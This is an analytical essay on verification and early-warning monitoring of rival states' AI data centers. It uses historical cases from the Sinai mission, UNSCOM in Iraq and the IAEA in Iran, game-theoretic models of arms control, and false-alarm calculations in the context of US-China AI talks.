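Permanent bodies also depend on their most powerful members. In July 1979 the Soviet Union vetoed an extension of the UN force's mandate in the Sinai, and Egypt and Israel had to ask the Americans to take over its monitoring. Either the United States or China could use its Security Council veto to end a monitoring mission that needed the Council's renewal. The force that replaced the American mission in 1982 avoids this problem because Egypt, Israel and the United States set it up outside the UN. It still depends on its hosts for access, and an unnamed Israeli official told Israel Hayom (2025) that Egypt had refused to let the force's inspectors examine tunnels in the Sinai.

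The IAEA's loss of access in Iran has led some supporters of an AI agency to lower their expectations. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks such an agency may eventually be necessary because countries share many goals, such as keeping AI under human control and preventing it from making biological weapons easy to build, but doesn't expect it to settle the harder geopolitical disputes. Early warning is among those disputes, because a government's most valuable project may be the one its rival fears.

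A non-governmental technical body would probably understand the models best. METR's access at Anthropic shows that a company will let such outsiders see a great deal, and that they can publish conclusions the company dislikes. *AI Governance* (2026) describes how various institutions lose their independence, although it proposes a research institute that would need no access to companies' models, not a monitor. Government bodies can fall when policy changes, as the US AI Safety Institute did in less than two years. Universities have their own politics, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Bodies that depend on industry money tend to drift toward the industry's consensus.

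Foundation grants could solve the money problem, but an American nonprofit would still have to obey American courts and security officials. China would have little reason to expect it to raise an alarm about a secret American project, and the United States could have the same doubt about a Chinese institute. These groups could be more useful if evaluators approved by both sides supplied the technical judgment for an official monitor. The Sinai mission divided the work in a similar way. A private company provided its technicians, while a government official signed each report and took responsibility for it.

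Instruments could report to both capitals at once, so nobody would have to decide whether to release the data. The Sinai teletypes came close to this, although a person wrote the messages. At a data center, each side could examine the meters before installation and then receive identical copies of their readings. Cankaya's fiber-optic splitters apply the same idea by giving the host a copy of everything the monitor's devices send out. An automatic system would be the fastest option, and it would be hard for either government to tamper with it without the other noticing.

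It would also deliver every false alarm to both governments. Sinai's sensors averaged more than eight activations an hour, and people on site had to find out that most were harmless. Power meters at data centers would raise false alarms too, and without people on site, nobody could go and ask what caused them. Vannoni warns that wrong or incomplete information can harm relations more than none at all, and recommends agreeing from the start on how to handle false positives. Raw readings may also reveal more about the host's work than a short report would.

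A combination of monitors looks more practical than any single one. Instruments that both sides had examined could send a few agreed measurements to both capitals, and resident inspectors from the rival state could investigate anything unusual. A third state or an international agency could chair a commission to settle disputes, as the UN did in the Sinai, but it should have no power to delay an alarm. The parties would also need to agree on taxes, liability and communication lines before they announced an opening date.

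### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI warnings in September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposed notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security and report that mistrust remains a serious obstacle. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes one part of the talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, held while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

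After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears about AI, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

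In October the U.S. and Chinese governments were considering AI cooperation as a possible result of their leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24 Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*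 (2026), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Neither government appears to have proposed allowing foreign inspectors or instruments in its data centers. The closest announced topic is pre-deployment assessment. The planned channel resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers more than the Sinai mission, because each government would decide when to send a warning. That could work for an accident that frightens both governments, such as a model that escapes and attacks computers in several countries, but a government that was secretly racing ahead would have no reason to use the channel. If the two governments later accepted a monitor, it could send its alarms through the existing channel, and they would not have to set up a channel during a crisis.

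## What would monitoring reveal to a would-be attacker?

A monitor who can tell a rival that a dangerous training run has begun also knows where it is running, and perhaps when it will end. A government planning an attack would want the same facts. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the *transparency-security trade-off* and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. They trace it through the disputes over Iraq's weapons, the conferences between the world wars, and the Cold War.

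Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control fails because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base more effectively, or may discover that the host is weaker than its enemies thought. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. If both sides would save money by not arming, and inspectors could catch any cheating, the two sides ought to reach an agreement.

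### When rivals can still agree

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm, while another watches it and can respond by attacking or by arming too. Let $m$ be the chance that the watching state detects a secret effort that has not yet succeeded. If $m$ is too low, cheating is worth the risk. If the host opens up enough to make $m$ very high, the watching state may learn so much that it would rather exploit its advantage than keep the agreement. The two can agree only if some level of openness avoids both problems:

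$m_{\min} \le m \le m_{\max}$

The lower limit depends on the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the model's discount for future periods, it is

$m_{\min} = \frac{(\lambda G - k)/S - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, $k$ its cost, $G$ how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after getting caught, and $S$ what the two states together gain from the agreement. Suppose $k$ is 1, $G$ is 30 and $S$ is 10. If a secret effort has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the watching state needs a 37.5 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, it needs about 71 percent. So if AI research speeds up, a host will probably have to open its data centers further to reassure a rival.

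The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether the host was cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation. This suggests that engineers could help an agreement as much by reducing what else an instrument reveals as by making it more sensitive.

Coe and Vaynman's model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that everyone learns at once when a secret effort succeeds, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength, but a state with a dangerous new AI model might hide it and use it to build a better one. The model also leaves out false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman note that a high rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, since an honest host could still face punishment. Finally, it covers promises not to arm, whereas a host that agreed only to early warning would not have to give up a training run. That host would also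 get less in return. Its main benefits would be a similar view of its rival's sites and a lower risk that the rival would attack by mistake. Making the arrangement mutual does not remove the trade-off, since Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and both are open to monitoring.

Historical cases are a useful guide to what rivals might accept. In the 1920s and early 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and checking on it would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called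 the "bareness of the cupboard".

Rivals can watch a gigawatt data center being built without anyone's permission, as they could with a battleship. It is harder for them to see from outside what its chips are computing, as it was with an aircraft factory's plans.

Negotiators can ease the trade-off, as they did for the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections of missile facilities, then decided it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too many American secrets. In later talks it asked for access to only one production plant. It also devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials accepted these rules even though they knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

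New sensors can also help by letting a state see more from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed freeze on nuclear arms failed in 1964, and similar talks later succeeded, because spy satellites had improved. But better sensors also help spies. *How Technology Changes Arms Control* (Vaynman and Hodges, 2021) discusses an article by Vaynman whose title names both effects, "Better Monitoring and Better Spying". For data centers, better analysis may matter as much as better sensors. Power readings that today show only that a site is training a model might reveal something about the model's design when analyzed with the software of 2030, so a host has to consider what a rival could learn from stored readings years later.

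### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure Iraq gave up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear program. UNSCOM used intelligence from several governments, and the United States also got intelligence through UNSCOM.

Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the Clinton administration confirmed it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts that bore on disarmament and kept the rest, according to a January 1999 *Washington Post* report summarized by the Arms Control Association. Administration officials said they had obtained the extra material while helping the inspectors. They blamed Iraq, because the organizations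 that guarded its illicit weapons also guarded the regime.

In March 1999 the *Post* reported a more damaging allegation, still unproven, that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras and had used them to listen to the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the two men who had led UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, denied knowing of any such operation. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Officials also told *Time* that inspectors had carried radio scanners around Iraq in their backpacks.

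On December 16, 1998, American and British forces began bombing Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, they used about 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets. The two governments had ordered the attack three days earlier, expecting Butler to report that Iraq was not cooperating fully, which he then did.

The United States may have used what it learned through UNSCOM to help choose the targets. An article on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS 1999) alleges that Washington had taken control of UNSCOM's intelligence work largely to get information for future bombing, but notes that press accounts disagreed about which agencies were involved and what they had done. The order of events fits the allegation but does not prove it.

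Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, whose bodyguards came from the same office that concealed the weapons programs. Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a bold claim, because the war had several causes and Iraq planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended. A rival state could easily make the same mistake about a data center, where a host that kept inspectors out of one hall might be hiding a training run or protecting its intelligence service's computers.

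A UN panel reviewed the collapsed inspection program in Iraq in March 1999. It wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive than before, but recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Annan, Butler and Ekeus worried that the spying charges would make future arms control agreements harder to verify.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

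Iran has made two different complaints about the IAEA, one of them about conclusions the agency had announced openly. In June 2025, after Israel attacked, Iran accused the agency of having given Israel an excuse. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that his warnings about Iran's activities "could never be conceived as a justification" for war, according to Stickings (2025).

The other complaint is that the inspecting agency leaks secrets. In November 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the first site struck in June was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known where it was. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025) reports the claim but does not confirm it. Grossi dismissed accusations that the agency had passed information to Israel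 as "lies", according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). He said the bombed sites and much of what went on inside them were well known to the public. The newspaper does not report any answer about the fuel-plate plant.

Eslami repeated the charge in early November 2026 in an interview with the Russian broadcaster RT. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) quotes him as saying that Grossi had in effect become an enemy of Iran and was "relaying information" to its other enemies. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* (2026) carried the same accusation. Prensa Latina mentions no evidence for it and says the IAEA did not immediately respond.

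Iran had declared nuclear sites to the IAEA, and Israel and the United States bombed some of them, but it has not been established that the agency leaked anything. The attackers had other sources. Israeli officials find the accusation of a leak ironic, because Israel's intelligence service raided Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and gave the agency much of what it knows about the program. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that the United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear program. Iran cited that offer when it asked the agency to keep its information confidential.

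IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has accused Iran of obtaining highly confidential agency documents some years ago, according to JNS. A monitor of data centers would also hold material that both rivals would want to steal.

Whether or not the leak happened, the accusation has made it harder for the agency to get access. Iran has given its fear that the agency would pass classified information to Iran's attackers as a reason for refusing access, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). A monitor of AI sites could lose its access without ever leaking anything, because it cannot prove that it has kept a secret.

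### What is still secret about a data center?

A monitor could disclose four main kinds of information about a data center, and they differ in how much the public already knows.

| Information | What is already public | What monitoring could add |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Most very large sites, from images, permits and announcements | A complete list of declared sites, including smaller ones |
| Activity | Very little | Whether a site is training models or running them, and on what scale |
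| Timing | A few company statements | When a run started and roughly when it will end |
| Trade secrets | Research papers and some open models | Model designs, training methods and software |

More is publicly known about American AI data centers than about Chinese ones. Epoch AI publishes estimates for dozens of large sites, many of them American. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press and privately owned facilities than for a more secretive one, because rivals already know so much about the open state. On that reasoning, sharing a list of sites would be riskier for China than for the United States, so China might want something in return, such as details of how American sites are used.

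At the largest sites, location is therefore the host's smallest concern. Trade secrets matter more to a competitor than to an attacker, and a warning can leave them out. METR's report on Anthropic, for example, gave its main conclusions without the redacted evidence behind them. The timing of a run is much harder to protect, because that is what the warning reports. An early-warning monitor, unlike a treaty body, can't delay its report until the run is over and the dates are of little use to an attacker.

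The risk also depends on what else happens at the site. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off most severe where inspectors must look near unrelated secrets, as in Saddam's palaces. A site that trained commercial models in one hall and processed military intelligence in the next would pose the same problem. A host could reduce it by moving the military work elsewhere before inspectors arrived, although this might be expensive.

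### Is exposure a danger or a source of stability?

Coe and Vaynman treat a host's exposure as a drawback that an agreement has to limit. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, see it partly as a benefit, because a state whose project was hidden or perfectly protected would have less reason to hold back.

The two positions are closer than they look, because much of the disagreement is about how much monitoring would add to what a rival already knows. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that sabotage is already feasible, opening a site changes the military balance very little, and Coe and Vaynman's model then predicts that the rivals can agree. If the rival's main difficulty is instead knowing what a site is doing and when, monitoring would give it considerable new power, and the host would have reason to refuse.

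The second possibility seems more likely for a site that trains frontier models. If MAIM's critics are right that rivals cannot observe AI progress well, monitoring would supply what a would-be attacker lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that this is the purpose of monitoring, and that a well-informed rival is less dangerous than a frightened one. But a host is unlikely to accept this unless it gets an equally good view of the rival's sites. Iran's best-known nuclear sites were public and under inspection, and that did not protect them. (Iran was not one of two comparable powers able to disable each other's projects, so its experience is weak evidence against MAIM.)

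### What the safeguards cost in warning

Designers have proposed several ways to limit what a monitor discloses. Each gives up some of the warning.

Managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets, works well when the secret and the evidence are in different places. The 2015 Iran deal went further and provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases, where, as Coe and Vaynman note, inspectors might have gathered targeting information. This left unmonitored the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives of the kind a bomb requires. At a data center, the training software is both a trade secret and the best evidence of what a run is for, so the host can't hide the secret without hiding the evidence. Managed access also delays the response to an alarm, by at least a day if the host gets 24 hours to cover its equipment.

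A yes-or-no output, such as the verdict that Hendrycks and colleagues want from an AI inspector, discloses far less than raw measurements. A power meter that takes two readings a second sends 172,800 numbers a day, while a yes-or-no device could send one answer. But the recipient can't judge from that answer alone how seriously to take it. Suppose a device catches 95 percent of dangerous runs, raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000, and monitors a site where a dangerous run begins about once in 1,000 days. Roughly half of its alarms will be false, and someone would still have to inspect the site to find out which.

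Even if the device gives only one yes-or-no answer at a time, a rival that may choose a new question each day can combine the answers. It can ask whether the host is using more than 50,000 of its 100,000 chips, then, depending on the answer, more than 25,000 or 75,000, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the number to a range of about 100, provided that it stayed the same. The host would therefore want to fix the question in advance, as the INF negotiators did. But fixing it makes the device less useful when the host starts a new kind of work that nobody had thought to ask about.

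A third safeguard is to let the monitor hold the detailed data and pass on only its conclusions. Coe and Vaynman observe that a trusted third party could in principle avoid the trade-off. In practice, each side must believe that the monitor will report honestly and that the other side has not penetrated it, which is hard to believe after UNSCOM. Under Cankaya's proposal from MIRI, the host would keep the data and give the monitor only hashes, so a thief who broke into the monitor's files would find little of use. But the host could refuse to produce the originals during a crisis, and the monitor would then know immediately that something was wrong without knowing what it was.

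A host can protect itself by making measurements less detailed before anyone else sees them. The simplest method is to average them over longer periods, but this can make the warning useless by removing the short-term patterns that distinguish training from inference. It would be better to analyze frequent readings inside a sealed device at the site and release one result a day. Both sides would have to trust the device, and the result could be up to a day old.

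The monitor could also report the location less precisely, for instance by saying that one of a country's declared sites had started an unannounced run but not which one. This would help an attacker much less, and the rival could still ask the host government for an explanation. However, the rival's own inspectors could not check the answer unless someone told them which site to visit.

These delays add up. The 10,000-chip site in the earlier examples takes about 2.9 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. If the device reports once a day and the host gets a day's notice before an inspection, the rival could have less than a day left when the inspectors arrive. The same two days would hardly matter in a 90-day run, so a host could ask for much stronger protection at sites too small to finish a dangerous run quickly.

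## Would a shared warning prevent an attack or prompt one?

A shared warning could prevent an attack by replacing a rival's guesses with information. It could also prompt one if a frightened government took it to mean that only days were left to act. The outcome would depend mostly on how often alarms were false and on what the two governments had agreed to do after an alarm.

### How notice could keep the peace

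A preventive war is one a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine cases in which a state can shift the balance of power by investing in its military. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may try to finish in secret, before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

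A large training run resembles such an investment, since a government can choose whether to start it and can try to hide it. On this theory, monitoring would help even when it found nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is secretly training a dangerous model, and that monitors would catch such a run 87 percent of the time. If they raise no alarm, the probability falls to

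$\frac{0.10 \times 0.13}{1 - 0.10 \times 0.87} \approx 1.4\%$

Leaving false alarms aside, the lack of an alarm lowers the estimated probability of a secret run below 5 percent, so a government that would have attacked at 5 percent no longer has a reason to. This assumes that the secret run would take place at a declared site. If half of the suspicion concerns undeclared sites, the lack of an alarm lowers the probability only to 5.9 percent, and the same government might still attack.

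Warning also makes a secret run less tempting. Let $B$ be what the host gains by finishing one, $s$ the chance that the rival finds out and stops it in time, and $X$ the harm that the host then suffers on top of losing the run. The host has reason to try only if

$(1-s)B > sX$

Deterring the host takes a penalty as large as the prize when $s$ is 50 percent, but only one ninth as large when $s$ is 90 percent. Good warning might therefore let governments rely on sanctions where they would otherwise have to threaten an attack.

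An innocent host benefits too, because it can explain an odd reading before anyone acts on it, much as the American monitors in the Sinai explained alarming noises to Egypt and Israel.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks the United States and China might both want reciprocal warning if neither expected a small lead in AI to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leading state would have no incentive to take part, because giving notice would weaken its advantage. The rivals would therefore probably find warning harder to arrange the more they feared each other.

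### How an alarm could start a war

A state that receives an alarm about a training run also has limited time to act, because destroying the data center after the run ends does not get rid of the finished model. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, an official who recommends on day 60 that the state wait for better evidence knows that an attack after day 90 would achieve little. The pressure to act therefore rises while the inquiry is still going on.

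Arnold's commentary for AI Frontiers describes the choice facing a government that thinks its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for clearer information, or it can attack in the belief that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. Each side knows the other is thinking this way, so each may conclude that it has to attack first. A shared alarm could speed this up, since the host would know that its rival had just received it. A host that feared an attack might move staff and equipment out of the building or put its air defenses on alert, and the rival could take either step as proof of guilt.

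Public statements can make it harder for leaders to back down. Political scientists call the damage leaders suffer for breaking their word *audience costs*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss these costs as a way to make American promises of restraint believable, but doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters would probably punish a president who promised to protect them from a rival's AI and then ignored a publicized alarm. This is a good reason to send alarms privately, although dozens of alarms a year would be hard to keep out of the newspapers.

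Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to Arnold and other critics that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that with poor visibility and no cooperation, states would drift toward early or mistaken attacks anyway. This is the right comparison because without a shared alarm, states would rely on rumors from spies. But a rumor rarely comes with an end date, and officials can more easily disregard it.

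### What is a single alarm worth?

The best available rates for a whole site come from the simulated power meter of Kimpson and colleagues. After a day of readings it caught 87 percent of the best-hidden training runs, with a target of one false alarm in 1,000 monitored runs. Suppose monitors install such meters at 100 declared sites and start a fresh test at each site every day. In a year they should expect

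$100 \times 365 \times 0.001 = 36.5$

false alarms, or one every ten days. If one real hidden run also occurs during the year, the probability that any given alarm is real is

$\frac{0.87}{0.87 + 36.5} \approx 2.3\%$

Nobody has measured these rates at a working data center. Even in the simulation, three false alarms in 2,000 days are consistent with a true rate from 0.05 to 0.44 percent. Across that range, the number of false alarms would rise from 18 to 160 a year, and the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 5 to 0.5 percent.

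A more sensitive meter would hardly help. Even if it caught every hidden run, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 2.7 percent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90 percent would raise it to 19 percent. Monitors could greatly reduce false alarms by running one test for months without restarting it. But the test accumulates evidence, so a long quiet period would offset the evidence of a run that began later and delay the alarm.

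The earlier rule for when to act, $p > F/(F+M)$, also applies to such an alarm. With $p$ at 2.3 percent, an attack makes sense only if missing a dangerous run would do at least 42 times as much harm as attacking an innocent site. A government that saw a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence might believe this. But attacking a nuclear-armed state could also threaten the attacker's existence, in which case the ratio would be far below 42.

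An inquiry does far less harm than an attack, so a 2 percent chance is enough to justify an inquiry. The table shows how two steps could change the odds if each step clears 95 percent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10 percent of the real runs. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

| Stage | False alarms remaining per year | Real runs remaining per year | Chance that the alarm is real |
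|---|---|---|---|
| The meter raises an alarm | 36.5 | 0.87 | 2% |
| The host offers no explanation that monitors can confirm | 1.8 | 0.78 | 30% |
| Inspectors visit and find no harmless cause | 0.09 | 0.70 | 89% |

By the last stage, a government would have a warning worth taking to its leaders, but 30 percent of real runs would have escaped detection, some because the meter missed them and others because the host's cover story was convincing enough. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, and they might not be, because a host that had prepared a convincing cover story would probably have prepared the building to match.

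### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

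Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, given that every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that most needed inspectors. A compromise on AI could fail in the same way by covering large training runs but leaving out AI research done through inference.

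At 100 data centers, seven random inspections a year would cover about 19 percent of the alarms, and three would cover 8 percent. If the host's explanations first cleared most of the false alarms, as in the table, between two and three alarms a year would remain. Even three inspections, Khrushchev's number, would then usually be enough. Negotiators who cannot agree on a quota might therefore do better to work on the cheap steps that come before an inspection.

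### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a device for communicating with military commanders about a nuclear launch. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

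Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. A host that announces a training run could have the same problem if its notice reaches a foreign ministry but not the people watching the meters. To prevent this, the monitoring team should receive every notice directly and confirm receipt.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was, and some doubt that Russia came close to launching. Relations with the West were fairly good at the time, and no second missile followed the first. At a tenser time, the same signal might have been more convincing. The same is true of alarms from data centers. If a crisis leads a government to expect ten hidden runs a year instead of one, it will put the chance that an identical alarm is real at 19 percent. An alarm is therefore most likely to persuade leaders when they are already frightened,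 even if the meter is no more accurate.

Yeltsin had minutes to decide, whereas an alarm from a data center would normally leave governments days or weeks. That extra time is the best reason to think they could handle such alarms calmly, provided they had agreed beforehand how to use it.

### After the alarm

The rival states would consult first, and the United States and China have at least agreed to create a channel they could use. Before their presidents met in September 2026, economic officials from the two countries discussed giving each other early warning of potential AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments' announcements of the channel, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use different names for the technology. The White House refers to "SI incidents", using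 President Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". The difference is probably harmless, but officials should not have to resolve it during an emergency. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as Wu reported, and these might matter more than the AI channel if a warning came during a confrontation at sea.

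If the host's explanation did not settle the matter, the monitor could ask for a special inspection, a visit outside the normal schedule. Daley sketches how this might work under an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. The parties would decide in advance what counted as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. Requiring them to declare large runs would also reduce alarms, since announced runs would not come as a surprise.

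A host could also pause the suspicious job while inspectors traveled to the site. Baker and colleagues list a request for a temporary pause among the responses to ambiguous evidence under a treaty, but nobody seems to have worked out how one would operate after a warning. The job would make no progress during the pause, so the rival would no longer have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. Inspectors could easily check the pause, because a power meter would show within minutes that thousands of chips had stopped working.

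A pause would cost an innocent host fairly little. At the earlier price of $500,000 for 16 chips, a site with 10,000 chips represents about $310 million of hardware. Spread over five years, that comes to roughly $170,000 for each idle day, and less if the chips do some other permitted work. A host racing for dominance would also lose time, which is worth more to it than the money. Patell and Guest explain that a costly action can reveal a state's intentions, and a pause might do so because it would hurt a racing host more than an innocent one. A refusal would be informative for the same reason. But a pause at one site doesn't show what is happening at the others, and a patient cheater could accept a short pause.

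The 10,000-chip site in the earlier examples could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under three days, so the timetable there would have to be tight. The host might have six hours to explain the alarm. If it could not, it would pause the job until inspectors had visited. At a site running a 90-day job, the same steps could take a week or two without much risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a rougher process, in which states continually discuss red lines and keep some of them vague. They add that if all other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can signal that a rival has crossed a line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, starts from a stricter view of deterrence, in which a state clearly communicates the red line and credibly commits to penalizing anyone who crosses it.

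Vagueness may have some value against a government that is deliberately testing how far it can go, but it works badly for alarms. If only about one in 43 alarms is real, sabotage meant as a message will mostly hit hosts that don't know what they are suspected of doing. The steps of the inquiry should be precise, even if governments prefer not to say what they would do once it ends.

### If the host cuts the feed

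If a host stops sending data, the other state loses both the warning that monitoring could give and the reassurance of seeing nothing alarming. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to saying how the other state should interpret this. They write that if a state hardens its AI project against attack and dismisses demands for transparency despite rising pressure, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

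A single dead feed is too little evidence for that inference. If each of the 100 feeds failed by accident on one day in 1,000, the monitor would see another 36 unexplained outages a year, as many as the false alarms. Most would have ordinary causes, such as a cut cable or a botched software update. The parties could handle a short outage like an alarm, with a deadline for an explanation followed by a visit. A second feed on a separate line would also help, because two independent lines should rarely fail on the same day.

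If every feed from a country goes dead at once, an accident is unlikely, but the host government may still be innocent. A government that expects an attack has good reason to stop showing the attacker which sites are busy. Innocent and guilty hosts might both cut their feeds in a serious crisis, so a rival would learn little from the silence about which kind it faced. Iran's loss of trust in its inspectors after the 2025 attacks suggests that this can happen, and Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows how easily outsiders can mistake fear for guilt.

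An agreement could make silence easier to interpret by giving a frightened host a less drastic option than ending its reports. For example, it might let the host send only one yes-or-no report a day during a crisis, as long as the meters kept storing full readings in a sealed box on the site. The rival would temporarily get a poorer warning, but an innocent host could later open the box to show that it had been telling the truth. If a host refused even this option, its silence would be much stronger evidence against it.

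### Would nuclear powers attack each other's data centers?

The danger of a mistaken attack depends on how likely states are to attack at all. Patell and Guest note that experts differ sharply on the likelihood of a preventive conflict over AI, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 RAND working paper led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI program. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop the program, and physical strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United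 States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an explosive rate.

A data center looks harmless from the outside, which may help protect it from attack. A monitor that could show a rival that an intelligence explosion was under way would remove this protection just when the rival had the most reason to attack. Warning might therefore prevent attacks based on suspicion alone, but make a rival more willing to consider an attack in the rare case when the suspicion was correct. Supporters of MAIM would say that deterrence should work this way.

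American strategists have begun to discuss such attacks openly. In August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AI that matches humans at most tasks. Jacob Stokes wrote the proposal, which Wilkins (2026) reported on in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. At an online event in September, Stokes said that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. The options he discussed included strikes on Chinese data centers, which he conceded could lead to full-scale war.

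Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a US strike on its AI data centers as a declaration of war and hit targets in the United States, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Hu said he was giving this warning to deter an attack. The American defense analyst William Hartung called the idea of bombing data centers over their possible use for advanced AI extremely reckless. Neither man speaks for a government, but their comments make it harder to assume that a strike would stay limited.

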